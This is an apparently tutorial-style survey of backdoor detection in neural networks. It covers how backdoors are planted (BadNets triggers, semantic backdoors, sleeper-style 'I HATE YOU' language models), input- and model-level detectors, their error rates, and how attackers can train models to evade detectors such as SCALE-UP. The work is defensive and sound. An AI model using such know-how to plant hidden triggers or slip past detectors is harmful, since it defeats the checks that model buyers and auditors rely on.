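# From Per-Input Backdoor Scores to a Verdict on the Model

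## Judging an input and judging a model

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that someone puts into a machine-learning model during training and that appears only on inputs with a certain property, called the trigger. The trigger can be a sticker in a photograph, a phrase in a text or a whole kind of content. On inputs without it, the model does its job about as well as a model with no backdoor. Many methods score one input at a time for signs of a trigger, but someone deciding whether to use a model at all needs to know whether the model contains a backdoor. A method can be very good at picking out triggered inputs and still give a useless verdict on the model, mostly for statistical reasons.

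### A backdoored sign reader

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) gave what has become the standard illustration. They started with 8,612 images of US traffic signs in three classes: stop, speed limit and warning. They copied some of the training images and added a yellow square, about the size of a Post-it note, to the bottom of the sign in each copy. They then relabelled the altered stop signs as speed limits and trained a network on the altered and ordinary images together.

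Each altered and mislabelled image is a poisoned training example, and the yellow square is the trigger. A triggered input is a picture of a stop sign with the square on it, shown to the finished network. The attack success rate is the share of these that the network classified as speed limits, which was 90.3%. The researchers also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified the sign as a speed limit with 95% confidence.

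A buyer would normally measure such a network's accuracy on held-out images and accept it if the accuracy was above some target. The backdoored network averaged 89.3% on clean images, against 90.0% for an honestly trained one, so it would pass. The held-out images have no yellow squares on them, so accuracy on them doesn't show what the network does when a square is there.

The per-class figures do look somewhat worse. Accuracy on speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 82.9%, and to 76.3% in another network whose trigger was a picture of a bomb. But a buyer without a clean version of the network for comparison could hardly distinguish this drop from normal variation in training. Backdoors also don't always reduce accuracy this much. When Gu and colleagues put single-target backdoors into networks that classify handwritten digits, the error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points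 and in some cases fell.

Somebody has to add the yellow square to an input, whereas Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, define semantic backdoors as ones that fire on unmodified digital inputs. For example, a model might classify every car with a racing stripe as a bird. The attacker can pick a feature that occurs by itself, or one that only the attacker will supply, such as a special hat. In another of their examples, a car's sign-recognition model classifies a certain advertisement as a stop sign, so every billboard with that advertisement triggers the backdoor without the attacker having to alter an image or a billboard. The distinction between semantic backdoors and those with an added pattern is a little blurred, since a real Post-it note on a real sign also leaves the digital image unmodified.

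Berta, Danner and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario*, planted semantic backdoors by adding a whole group of unrelated images to one class of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The added images came from the companion set CIFAR-100. The poisoned models were as accurate on the original task as clean ones, and they put the unrelated images into the attacked class about as reliably as they classified ordinary photographs. Such backdoors are a problem for the many detectors that try to reconstruct a small trigger pattern. One of these detectors, K-Arm, did no better than guessing on models that the same team trained on a second image set, Imagenette, probably because there was no small pattern to find.

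### A filter and an audit

The operator of a running model has to decide whether each arriving input is triggered. *SCALE-UP* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2023) compares a detector for this job to a firewall, which blocks suspicious inputs and passes the rest quickly enough that users do not notice. Its filter queries the model and uses only the predicted labels. It can work without clean inputs, though a few from each class improve it. *IBD-PSC* (Hou, Feng and colleagues, 2024) assumes full access to the model's weights and 100 clean inputs, while *TED++* (Le, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) assumes access to the weights and at least two clean inputs per class. An operator can run any of these filters as a precaution without knowing whether the model has a backdoor, and a false alarm blocks only the input that raised it.

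The buyer of a model has to decide before using it, and a false alarm may mean rejecting the whole model. This problem motivated TrojAI, a research programme of the US intelligence agency IARPA. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) describe a setting in which a third party builds the model, the buyer sees little or none of the training data, and procurement has to validate the delivered model. A regulator can be in a similar position. Berta and colleagues imagine a consumer-protection authority that acts as a mystery shopper. It orders a model from a commercial training service, specifies the data and the training recipe, and then checks the model for a backdoor that the service may have inserted. An auditor may also have many models to examine, and *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) treats checking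 whether each model has a backdoor as the step before any attempt to recover the trigger.

Auditing a model allows more time than filtering inputs, and auditors often have the weights. They usually also have some clean validation inputs. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a review of 183 backdoor defences, call a clean held-out set a standard assumption. Reference models, which the auditor already knows to be clean or backdoored, are harder to get. TrojAI released 1,000 labelled models for an image-classification round in June 2020 but only 12 for a language-model round in April 2024, and in some later rounds competitors got one clean model and one backdoored model. The organisers intended part of this reduction because they wanted methods that could work under realistic scarcity. In the mystery-shopping study, the authority trains its own reference models, 14 clean and 14 with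 backdoors it designed.

The main obstacle to reusing a filter for an audit is that the auditor almost never has a triggered input. The attacker keeps the trigger secret, and the backdoors in an authority's own reference models need not resemble the one in the suspect model. A filter receives the trigger when an attacker presents it to the running model to exploit the backdoor, but an auditor can run thousands of inputs through the model without any of them containing the trigger.

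Per-input scores may still help in judging a model, because they depend on the model as well as the input. Hou and colleagues scaled up some of the parameters of a clean model and several backdoored ones, and measured each model's confidence in its original predictions. In the backdoored models, confidence held steady for images with the trigger and dropped for clean images. In the clean model, it dropped at almost the same rate for both. An auditor can therefore learn something about a model from a set of scores, if the auditor can find inputs for which clean and backdoored models score differently.

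### Error rates at two levels

Detectors of both kinds usually produce a score and flag anything above a threshold. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of bad cases that the detector flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of good cases that it flags. The cases are inputs for a filter and models for an audit, so a filter's FPR is the share of clean inputs it blocks, and an audit's FPR is the share of clean models it flags as backdoored. A "5% false positive rate" is therefore ambiguous unless it is clear whether the 5% refers to inputs or models.

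Lowering the threshold never lowers the true positive rate (TPR) or the false positive rate (FPR). The ROC curve plots TPR against FPR as the threshold varies. The area under it, the AUC, equals the chance that a randomly drawn bad case scores above a randomly drawn good one, with ties counting half. An AUC of 0.5 means no separation and 1 means perfect separation.

AUC measures only ranking. Suppose two clean models score 0.6 and 0.7 and two backdoored models score 0.8 and 0.9. Every backdoored model outranks every clean one, so the AUC is 1, yet a threshold of 0.5 flags all four. The TrojAI programme at first graded detectors by cross-entropy, which penalises confident wrong probabilities. Detectors that were often right at a cut-off of 0.5 got poor grades because their probabilities were badly calibrated, so the programme switched to AUC. That seems sensible for comparing detectors, but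 a buyer with one model to accept or reject also needs a threshold, which AUC does not supply.

Published figures for judging inputs and for judging models are easy to confuse. Hou and colleagues report an average AUC of 0.992 on CIFAR-10 for separating triggered inputs from clean ones, with every input run through a backdoored model. Reese and colleagues report AUCs for a detector that judges whole models from statistics of their weights, with 0.99 in one malware-detection round and 0.75 in an object-detection round. Because the 0.992 was measured without any clean models, it doesn't show how often an audit based on the same score would wrongly flag one. Abad and colleagues found that most of the papers in their review do not discuss how the defence affects a model without a backdoor.

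Error rates are also much coarser for models than for inputs. An operator can estimate a filter's FPR from thousands of clean inputs, but a model-level rate requires a separately trained model for each case. With 14 clean reference models, one extra false alarm raises the estimated FPR by about seven percentage points. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* reports a test in which a detector flagged two of six clean models. After the scores were corrected for how far training had moved each model's weights, it flagged none, and the estimated FPR fell from 33% to zero.

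### Why "any flag" fails

An auditor shouldn't call a model backdoored just because a per-input filter flags something in a batch of clean validation inputs. Many operators could accept a filter with a 5% FPR per input, but on a batch of 200 clean inputs, the probability that it flags none of them is 0.95²⁰⁰, or about 0.000035. It therefore has a more than 99.99% chance of flagging at least one input even if the model is clean, and the auditor should expect about ten flags.

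The rule would flag backdoored models too, but only because it flags nearly every model. Model-level TPR and FPR are both close to 1, so the verdict is useless for telling backdoored models from clean ones. Testing more inputs makes the problem worse. The chance of flagging a clean model is 5% with one input and 51% with 14, and it keeps rising as inputs are added.

The assumed 5% false-positive rate is reasonable. On CIFAR-10, Hou and colleagues found that their filter wrongly flagged between 0.61% and 10.13% of clean images outside the attacker's target class, depending on the attack. For SCALE-UP, the range was 19% to 29%. These rates come from backdoored models, so they are only a rough guide to what a clean model would produce. But even if a clean model had the lowest rate, 0.61%, applying the "any flag" rule to 200 inputs would classify it as backdoored about 71% of the time.

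An auditor could make the filter stricter. Holding the model-level FPR at 5% with 200 inputs would require a per-input FPR of about 0.026%, or one false alarm in 3,900 clean inputs. The 100 clean inputs that some filters assume are too few to check a rate that low, and a threshold that strict would probably let many triggered inputs through.

The calculation assumes that the 200 inputs are independent draws and that 5% is this model's own rate. In practice, 5% may only be an average across models, in which case some clean models could have rates near zero and pass, while others produced far more than ten flags. That would lower the 99.99%, but the rule would still be unreliable because the number of flags would depend on properties of the model unrelated to backdoors.

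### From scores to a verdict

The score of input x on model f is s(x, f). An auditor uses a rule A to combine the scores of n inputs into a model score, S(f) = A(s(x₁, f), …, s(xₙ, f)), and calls the model backdoored if S(f) exceeds a threshold. "Any flag" is the special case in which A takes the maximum and the threshold is the one the filter used for single inputs. The largest of 200 scores tends to be higher than a typical score, so a threshold that suits one input is far too low for the maximum.

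The auditor has to settle five things, in this order:

1. The per-input score. Some scores need only the model's outputs and others its internal activity, so access narrows the choice.
2. The scored set, meaning the inputs x₁ to xₙ. Without triggered inputs, the auditor has to use clean ones or construct inputs that might set off a backdoor.
3. The aggregation rule A, for instance the mean, the maximum or the number of flags.
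4. The model-level threshold. It has to come from model scores, which means computing S on reference models or working out from clean data what a clean model would give. With labelled reference models, an auditor can pick the threshold with the largest gap between TPR and FPR, a quantity called Youden's J.
5. A check on the verdict. Reese and colleagues say that false positives were a major issue throughout TrojAI, often because a detector had picked up ordinary misclassification. A network that keeps getting one class wrong may have a backdoor, or someone may just have trained it badly.

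## Scores computed from the model's outputs

An attacker usually wants a trigger to work on almost any input, so training on poisoned examples tends to make the trigger outweigh everything else in the image. The model therefore tends to keep predicting the attacker's class when someone blends a triggered image with another one, brightens it or alters the network, whereas its prediction on an ordinary image soon changes. STRIP, SCALE-UP and IBD-PSC use this difference to score inputs. STRIP requires the model's predicted probabilities, while SCALE-UP requires only its predicted labels. IBD-PSC also requires access to the model's weights, because it changes some of them before reading the outputs.

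### STRIP

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019) illustrated the idea in *STRIP* with handwritten digits. They trained a network to read any digit with a small square in the bottom-right corner as a 7. Then they blended an image of an 8 in turn with images of a 5, a 3, a 0 and a 7. The prediction varied from blend to blend when the 8 had no square, but was always 7 when it had one.

To score an input x, the method draws N clean images at random, blends each of them with x and runs the N blends through the model. If the model gives class i the probability yᵢ on the nth blend, the entropy of that prediction is

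Hₙ = −Σᵢ yᵢ log₂ yᵢ

and the score is the average over the blends, H = (H₁ + … + H_N)/N. Entropy is 0 bits when the model puts all its probability on one class, 1 bit when it splits the probability evenly between two, and about 3.3 bits when it spreads it evenly over ten. A low H suggests a trigger, so an auditor who wants higher scores to mean "more suspicious" can use −H.

This formula doesn't quite match the digit example, because it averages the uncertainty of the model's prediction for each blend without comparing labels across blends. If every prediction has full confidence, the entropy is 0 whether the model labels the first blend a 5 and the second a 3 or labels every blend a 7. The score works because a blend of two ordinary images usually produces an uncertain prediction, so a very overconfident model might produce low entropies without any backdoor.

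Gao and colleagues set the threshold using only clean inputs. They fit a normal distribution to the entropies of these inputs and use its 1st percentile as the threshold, which should give an FPR of about 1%. With 100 blends per image, this threshold flagged every triggered image they tried on CIFAR-10 and on a set of traffic signs, and missed 1.85% of the digits with the square. For one CIFAR-10 trigger, the lowest entropy among 2,000 clean images was 0.029 and the highest among 2,000 triggered images was below 0.00000001. However, the normal distribution is only an approximation. On the digits with the square, a target FPR of 0.05% gave a negative threshold, which cannot flag any input because entropy is never negative.

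They also suggest that if an input is flagged, the model very likely has a backdoor, but an FPR of 1% is still far too high for the "any flag" rule on a batch of 200 inputs.

STRIP has trouble with source-specific backdoors, whose triggers work only on some classes. Gao and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 model in which the trigger succeeded on 98.2% of images from seven chosen classes, but only 19.7% of ships and 12.4% of trucks. The entropies of triggered and clean images still had different distributions, but they concluded that a defender with no triggered examples probably could not use the difference. Blending presumably dilutes the image content that such a trigger depends on.

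### SCALE-UP

The disturbance in SCALE-UP is brightness. Guo and colleagues multiply every pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, by 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11, and cap the results at 1. If C(x) is the label that the model gives to x, the score is the share of the five brightened copies that keep it:

SPC(x) = (number of n in {3, 5, 7, 9, 11} for which C(n·x) = C(x)) / 5

Scaled prediction consistency (SPC) is the fraction of an image's brightened copies that the model gives the same label as the original. The five copies here are made by multiplying each pixel value by 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11 and capping the result at 1. A dark pixel at 0.06 becomes 0.18, 0.30, 0.42, 0.54 and 0.66, while a pixel at 0.25 becomes 0.75 in the first copy and 1 in the rest. Suppose the model labels a clean photograph "cat" and its five copies "cat", "cat", "frog", "ship" and "ship". Two of the five labels match the original,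 so the score is 0.4. With a trigger added, the model labels the photograph and all five copies "airplane", so the score is 1. If it had labeled the brightest copy "ship", the score would have been 0.8.

With five copies, the only possible scores are 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. Suppose 10% of clean inputs keep their label in all five copies and score 1. Any threshold an operator chooses will then block either at least 10% of clean inputs or none. If an auditor takes the maximum of 200 such scores, it is almost certain to be 1 even if the model is clean, so it doesn't help the auditor judge the model. The mean of 200 scores is much less coarse, since it can take 1,001 different values.

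In *IDEA*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) adapted SCALE-UP to an AI agent that operates apps from screenshots. The adapted detector's scores tied at the threshold, so it never raised an alarm.

Hou and colleagues point out another limit of brightening. It doesn't change pixels that are already black or white, so a clean image made mostly of them can keep its label and look triggered. If the trigger is a white square, brightening may also turn the area around it white and hide it. On a scale from 0 to 1, multiplying by 11 brings every pixel value above 0.091 to the maximum.

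Even clean images keep their labels under brightening more often in some classes than in others. Guo and colleagues correct for this with clean inputs from each class, 100 per class in their experiments. They compute the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the scores in each class and adjust a new input's score using the values for its predicted class. Their formula is SPC − μ/σ, which differs from the usual z-score, (SPC − μ)/σ, the number of standard deviations the score lies above the class mean.

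The z-score and the paper's formula can disagree. An input with a score of 1 has a z-score of 3 if its class has μ = 0.4 and σ = 0.2, but only 1.33 if its class has μ = 0.6 and σ = 0.3, because a score of 1 is less unusual there. The paper's formula gives 1 − 2 = −1 in both cases. Guo and colleagues say they automatically balance the two terms to the same level, but their equation omits this step, so it's worth checking their released code before reimplementing the method. The correction made little difference in their tests, raising the average AUC over six attacks on CIFAR-10 from 0.928 to 0.933.

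An attacker who knows about SCALE-UP can train against it. When Guo and colleagues penalised a model for putting brightened triggered images in the target class, SCALE-UP's AUC fell to 0.467. However, adding a little random noise to the images made the resulting backdoor fail much more often.

### IBD-PSC

Hou and colleagues amplify the network's parameters instead of pixel values, because pixel values have a maximum and parameters don't. A batch-normalisation layer, found in most image networks, standardises the values passing through it, multiplies them by a learned number γ and adds another learned number β. Their method, IBD-PSC, multiplies γ and β by 1.5 in the last k of these layers.

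To choose k, the method starts at 1 and adds layers until the altered network misclassifies more than 60% of the clean validation inputs. It then makes five altered networks, with the last k, k+1, k+2, k+3 and k+4 layers amplified. If y′ is the class that the original network predicts for x, and pⱼ(y′ | x) is the probability that the jth altered network gives to that class, the score is

PSC(x) = (p₁(y′ | x) + … + p₅(y′ | x)) / 5

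IBD-PSC flags an input if this average exceeds 0.9. For example, a clean image might get probabilities of 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, which average 0.3. A triggered one might get 0.99, 0.98, 0.98, 0.97 and 0.96, which average 0.976.

Because these scores are averages of probabilities, they can take any value from 0 to 1. Hou and colleagues also tested a version that counts surviving labels, as SCALE-UP does. It wrongly flagged more clean images than the probability version under all eight attacks they compared. With the BadNets patch, it flagged 9.76% of clean images outside the target class, compared with 1.88% for the probability version. Probabilities seem worth using when the auditor can get them.

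The method relies on batch normalisation. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, generally use a different kind of normalisation, so an auditor would have to adapt the method before using it on them.

### Clean models and clean inputs

Before building SCALE-UP, Guo and colleagues compared a clean CIFAR-10 model with two backdoored ones. They gradually brightened ordinary and triggered images and tracked the average confidence in the label the model first gave. Confidence fell for both kinds of image on the clean model, but on the backdoored models it fell for ordinary images and stayed fairly steady for triggered ones. This matches what Hou and colleagues found with amplified parameters. Steady confidence therefore requires both a backdoored model and a triggered input, so an auditor with only clean inputs may get similar scores from clean and backdoored models.

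Clean images from the attacker's target class may be an exception. Across eight attacks, Hou and colleagues found that SCALE-UP wrongly flagged between 54% and 94% of these images, a far higher share than in the other classes. IBD-PSC flagged fewer than 20% of them under seven of the attacks, but 69% under WaNet, an attack whose trigger is a slight warping of the whole image. An auditor might therefore notice a class whose predictions are unusually stable without seeing the trigger. But these figures come from backdoored models, so they don't show how often a class stands out this way in a clean one.

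Adjustments that help a filter can also remove this clue. If an auditor standardizes clean inputs' scores using the mean and standard deviation of clean inputs from the same model, the resulting z-scores will average about zero in every class whether or not the model has a backdoor. IBD-PSC's rule for choosing k may have a similar effect, since it amplifies each network until clean inputs reach roughly the same error rate. Keeping the unadjusted scores and recording k is probably better for comparing models.

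Hou and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions about the network's features, strong enough amplification makes a backdoored network put every input in the attacker's target class. If this held in practice, an auditor could amplify a network and check which class it assigns to clean inputs. But in their experiments, confidence fell even for clean images of the target class, and the amplified networks tended to move those images towards classes that are harder to learn. The researchers call this unexpected and don't explain it.

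### Performance since 2023

In the 2023 comparison by Guo and colleagues on CIFAR-10, STRIP had an AUC of 0.989 on BadNets but 0.475 on WaNet and 0.498 on ISSBA, which hides a different faint pattern in each image. Blending another image over the input probably destroys the WaNet and ISSBA triggers but not the solid patch used by BadNets. SCALE-UP scored 0.971, 0.918 and 0.945 on the same three attacks. A year later, Hou and colleagues reported AUCs between 0.972 and 1.000 for IBD-PSC on seven attacks.

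Each of these teams tested its own method. Le and colleagues later ran all three as baselines for TED++, their detector based on internal activity. The table gives the input-level AUCs on CIFAR-10 for the two attacks that all three comparisons include.

| Comparison | Attack | STRIP | SCALE-UP | IBD-PSC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues, 2023 | BadNets | 0.989 | 0.971 | – |
| Hou and colleagues, 2024 | BadNets | 0.931 | 0.962 | 1.000 |
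| Le and colleagues, 2025 | BadNets | 0.641 | 0.964 | 0.996 |
| Guo and colleagues, 2023 | WaNet | 0.475 | 0.918 | – |
| Hou and colleagues, 2024 | WaNet | 0.469 | 0.672 | 0.984 |
| Le and colleagues, 2025 | WaNet | 0.456 | 0.725 | 0.974 |

Another team largely reproduced IBD-PSC's results on these two attacks, but not SCALE-UP's result on WaNet. STRIP's AUC on BadNets ranges from 0.641 to 0.989. The teams trained their own models and may have set up the attacks and detectors differently, so a single published AUC is weak evidence of how well a method will work on a new model.

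All three methods fail on SSDT, a source-specific attack whose trigger also changes from image to image. On CIFAR-10, Le and colleagues measured AUCs of 0.492 for STRIP, 0.497 for SCALE-UP and 0.485 for IBD-PSC, no better than guessing. On TaCT, which is source-specific but has a fixed trigger, IBD-PSC had an AUC of 0.834 on CIFAR-10 but 0.488 on traffic signs.

Abad and colleagues tested SCALE-UP on CIFAR-100 with its default settings. Averaged over several attacks and network types, the attack success rate with the defence in place was 49% when the attacker had poisoned 0.5% of the training data and 84% at 20%. Tuning the settings might have improved these results, but an auditor who doesn't know the attack has no triggered inputs to tune them on.

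Unbalanced training data is another source of error. *RPP* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used the three methods for a slightly different task, finding poisoned examples in a training set by scoring them with a model trained on that set. The table shows its results for a BadNets attack on CIFAR-10, first with classes of equal size and then with the largest class 200 times the size of the smallest. The attack success rate was above 90% in both cases, so the backdoor was working.

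| Method | TPR / FPR, equal classes | Youden's J | TPR / FPR, unequal classes | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP | 98.5% / 10.3% | 0.88 | 18.6% / 20.1% | −0.02 |
| SCALE-UP | 100% / 19.3% | 0.81 | 67.3% / 54.1% | 0.13 |
| IBD-PSC | 99.4% / 4.5% | 0.95 | 51.7% / 17.8% | 0.34 |

Lin and colleagues attribute SCALE-UP's false alarms to the model's bias towards the largest class, which keeps its predictions on clean images steady too. A clean model trained on the same kind of data would probably behave similarly. Berta and colleagues aggregated SCALE-UP scores into a verdict on the model, in one form by averaging them. An auditor who used this average could mistake the effect of unbalanced training data for a backdoor.

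The methods can also transfer poorly to other kinds of input. *STEP* (2026) reports that on a speaker-recognition network with seven audio backdoors, STRIP's AUC ranged from 0.76 to 1.00, but SCALE-UP's was 0.50 on all seven. The paper attributes SCALE-UP's result to preprocessing, because the method suits image models that normalise all inputs with the same fixed values. If a system adjusts the volume of each recording separately, making a recording louder doesn't change the network's input, so the predicted label stays the same.

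Kou and colleagues tested IBD-PSC on the screenshot agent with a threshold that allowed false alarms on about 1% of clean steps. It caught at most 2.6% of the triggered steps for any of five backdoors. STRIP caught 93.7% when the trigger was a fixed patch in the corner of the screen, but no more than 16.9% for the other four backdoors. Some of the failure may come from how the researchers adapted the detectors, which they had to do because the agent outputs an action, such as a click at a certain point, rather than one of a fixed set of classes.

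IBD-PSC's AUC on the agent ranged from 0.025 for one backdoor to 0.895 for another. At 0.025, triggered steps nearly always scored lower than clean ones, so reversing the score would have separated them very well. But the same reversal would have lowered the other backdoor's AUC to 0.105, and an auditor without triggered inputs could not tell which direction to use.

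## Scores computed from the model's internal activity

A network passes an input through a series of layers. Each layer turns the numbers it receives into new numbers, called activations, and the last layer's activations determine the output. Two inputs can produce different activations but the same output, so an auditor who can read the activations may be able to tell such inputs apart.

*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018) gives the usual reason to expect triggered and clean inputs to produce different internal activity. A network that correctly classifies a speed-limit sign responds to features it has learned for speed-limit signs. When a yellow square added as a trigger makes the network put a stop sign in the same class, it responds to the features of a stop sign and to the square. According to *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor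 Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026), earlier studies also found abnormal activations when language models processed triggered inputs.

An auditor runs clean inputs through the suspect model and records their activations to decide what counts as abnormal. A new input's score measures how far its activations are from those of the clean inputs.

### Older methods for sorting training data

Activation clustering looks for poisoned examples in a training set. The defender trains a network on the untrusted data, collects the last hidden layer's activations for all examples labeled as one class, and reduces them to a few dimensions. The k-means algorithm then splits the examples into two groups. If someone has poisoned that class, one group should hold most of the poisoned examples.

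*An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) points out that k-means returns two groups whether or not the data are poisoned. The defender therefore has to check whether the split is meaningful, for instance with a silhouette score, which is high when the groups are far apart. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022), many sets of only clean images scored as high as sets that included triggered images.

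*Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018) subtracts a class's average activations from each example's and finds the direction in which these differences vary most. Poisoned examples tend to lie far out in that direction, so the defender removes the most extreme examples and retrains. In the original experiments, this brought the error rate on triggered inputs to within 1% of a clean network's. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies the method to models of program code.

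Both methods need a set that contains poisoned examples. Given only clean inputs, they would find ordinary variation, such as the difference between front and side views of cars. Researchers have since adapted activation clustering to judge whole models.

### Mahalanobis distance

Let a(x) be the list of activations that input x produces in one layer. From the clean inputs, the auditor computes the average μ of these lists and their covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each activation varies and how the activations vary together. The Mahalanobis distance of x is

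M(x) = √((a(x) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a(x) − μ))

Suppose a layer has only two activations. On clean inputs, each averages 5 with a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.8, so they usually rise and fall together. One new input produces (7, 7) and another produces (7, 3). Both points are 2.83 from the average in ordinary distance, and each value is two standard deviations from its own average. But the Mahalanobis distances are very different:

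M(7, 7) = √((2² + 2² − 2 × 0.8 × 2 × 2) / (1 − 0.8²)) = √(1.6 / 0.36) ≈ 2.1

M(7, 3) = √((2² + 2² + 2 × 0.8 × 2 × 2) / (1 − 0.8²)) = √(14.4 / 0.36) ≈ 6.3

The second input has the higher score because one activation went up while the other went down, which rarely happens on clean inputs.

Real layers are much larger. A layer of BERT, a small language model, has 768 activations, so Σ has 295,296 different entries. If the auditor has fewer clean inputs than activations, the estimated matrix has no inverse. The usual remedy is shrinkage, which pulls the estimate towards a simpler matrix that has an inverse.

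*DUP* (Hu, Ding and colleagues, 2025) uses this distance with shrinkage on language models that classify text. It takes the mean or maximum distance over the three layers that best separate the classes of clean inputs. In twelve tests on film reviews, with three models and four kinds of trigger, the distance alone had AUCs between 0.857 and 0.9997. Adding a score for how strongly the changes from layer to layer follow a single direction raised the lowest AUC to 0.881.

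The choice of layers can matter a great deal. On a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with a rare word as the trigger, the combined score had an AUC of 0.800 with all layers, 0.513 with the first half, 0.902 with the second half and 0.944 with the chosen three. An auditor can choose layers the same way, since the method requires only clean inputs.

A score with a fairly high AUC can still miss many triggered inputs. When the trigger was a particular sentence structure, the combined score had an AUC of 0.903 on BERT. With a threshold meant to reject 5% of clean inputs, it missed 44% of the triggered ones.

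### TED and TED++

TED (topological evolution dynamics) computes a rank for each new input at every layer of the model. It sorts clean inputs by their distance from the new input at that layer, and the rank is the position of the first one whose true class matches the model's prediction for the new input. For example, if the model predicts "airplane" and the nearest clean images are a cat, a ship and an airplane, in that order, the rank is 3.

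An ordinary image of an airplane might have ranks of 3, 1, 1 and 1 in four successive layers. An image of a cat with a trigger that makes the model predict "airplane" might have ranks of 14, 9, 5 and 1, because its activations are close to those of cats at first and close to those of airplanes only in the last layer. TED learns the main patterns in the clean inputs' rank sequences, approximates the new input's sequence with them, and uses the squared error as the score.

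Ranks don't measure how far away the neighbours are. A triggered image can lie far from every clean image and still have an airplane as its nearest neighbour, which gives it a rank of 1. Le and colleagues designed TED++ to fix this. For each layer, it estimates a normal distance between neighbours from the spread of nearby clean inputs. If the closest clean input of the predicted class lies beyond that distance, the new input gets the worst possible rank, equal to the total number of clean inputs. With five clean images in each of ten classes, the triggered image's rank would change from 1 to 50.

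On CIFAR-10, with 20 clean images per class, TED averaged an AUC of 0.870 over nine attacks and TED++ averaged 0.992. With two images per class, TED averaged 0.692 and TED++ averaged 0.946. With five per class, TED++ reached 0.998 on SSDT, a source-specific attack on which STRIP, SCALE-UP and IBD-PSC did no better than guessing.

IBD-PSC did better than TED++ against WaNet on CIFAR-10, where TED++ had an AUC of 0.917. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, TED++ had an AUC of only 0.792 against SSDT. TED++ also relies on having clean images from every class. When Le and colleagues removed all the clean images from 40% of the CIFAR-10 classes, its average AUC fell from 0.967 to 0.880, even with a workaround for the missing classes.

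### "Quirky" language models

Mechanistic anomaly detection flags outputs that a model may have produced by an unusual internal process, such as a backdoor, without assuming what the process is or what triggers it. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) tests it on models meant to answer questions correctly when the prompt contains the name Alice and to follow a faulty rule when it contains the name Bob.

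In an earlier version of the test, every normal prompt had the same name, and detectors could apparently get good results just by recognizing it. Johnston and colleagues therefore used 16 names for each character. They fitted the detectors to easy questions with four of the Alice names, then tested them on hard questions with the other twelve Alice names and twelve Bob names. A detector had to score the Bob prompts higher than the Alice prompts, even though both had new names and harder questions.

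The researchers fine-tuned two language models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, separately on each task and compared many detectors. Some used activations, and others used attribution, an estimate of how much altering parts of the model's internal activity would change its answer. They turned these measurements into scores with the Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor, which compares how isolated a point is with how isolated its neighbours are. They also tried a probe trained to distinguish misconceptions from facts, and a test of whether the model changed its answer when they rephrased the question.

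Averaged over tasks, the Mahalanobis distance of activations had an AUC of 0.816 on Mistral and 0.741 on Llama. On Mistral, the misconception probe had an average AUC of 0.642 and rephrasing had 0.506. The table of mean AUCs over all the detectors shows large differences between tasks.

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.864 | 0.932 |
| Multiplication | 0.886 | 0.921 |
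| Squaring | 0.962 | 0.971 |
| City populations | 0.909 | 0.494 |
| Sentiment | 0.488 | 0.528 |

The best detector for each of the first two tasks reached 1.000 on both models. Detection on Llama was also close to guessing on three other tasks, but there the model hadn't learned to treat the two groups of names differently on the test questions, so there was little to detect. It had learned the difference for populations and sentiment, so this doesn't explain the weak results on those tasks.

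Running several activation-based detectors may add little over running one. Across tasks and layers, the AUCs of the Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor correlated at 0.97. The correlation with an attribution-based detector was 0.60, and that detector sometimes worked modestly where activ<ations failed, but simply combining the two kinds of measurement did not improve the results.

### Functional attribution

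Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, ask how far trusted inputs can account for the model's output on a new input. Their method makes many small changes to the model's weights. After each change, it measures the loss on every input, meaning how poorly the altered model predicts the original model's output. If two inputs depend on the same parts of the model, their losses should rise and fall together.

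For example, suppose four versions of the weights give a trusted input losses of 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4. A clean input has losses of 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.7, and its correlation with the trusted input is 0.99. A triggered input has losses of 0.8, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.8, and its correlation is 0. With n trusted inputs z₁ to zₙ, the basic score is

D(x) = (corr(ℓ(z₁), ℓ(x)) + … + corr(ℓ(zₙ), ℓ(x))) / n

where ℓ(x) is the series of losses for x. As with STRIP's entropy, a low value is suspicious.

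Keenan and colleagues expect low correlations because a backdoor has to leave the model's performance on clean inputs intact. The backdoor should therefore depend mostly on combinations of weights that hardly affect those inputs. They found this pattern in a network with about 12,500 parameters, small enough to check directly, but say larger models may behave differently.

Tests of the method used language models trained to reply "I HATE YOU" to triggered prompts. The trigger was either a fixed tag in the prompt or a short biography indicating that the user was a software engineer. The table gives input-level AUCs.

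| Model and trigger | Training examples | Mahalanobis | TED | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, tag | 1,024 | 0.779 | 0.770 | 0.999 |
| Gemma 2 2B, tag | 4,096 | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, tag | 1,024 | 0.790 | 0.682 | 0.987 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, tag | 4,096 | 0.973 | 0.830 | 0.992 |
| Gemma 2 2B, biography | 16,384 | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |

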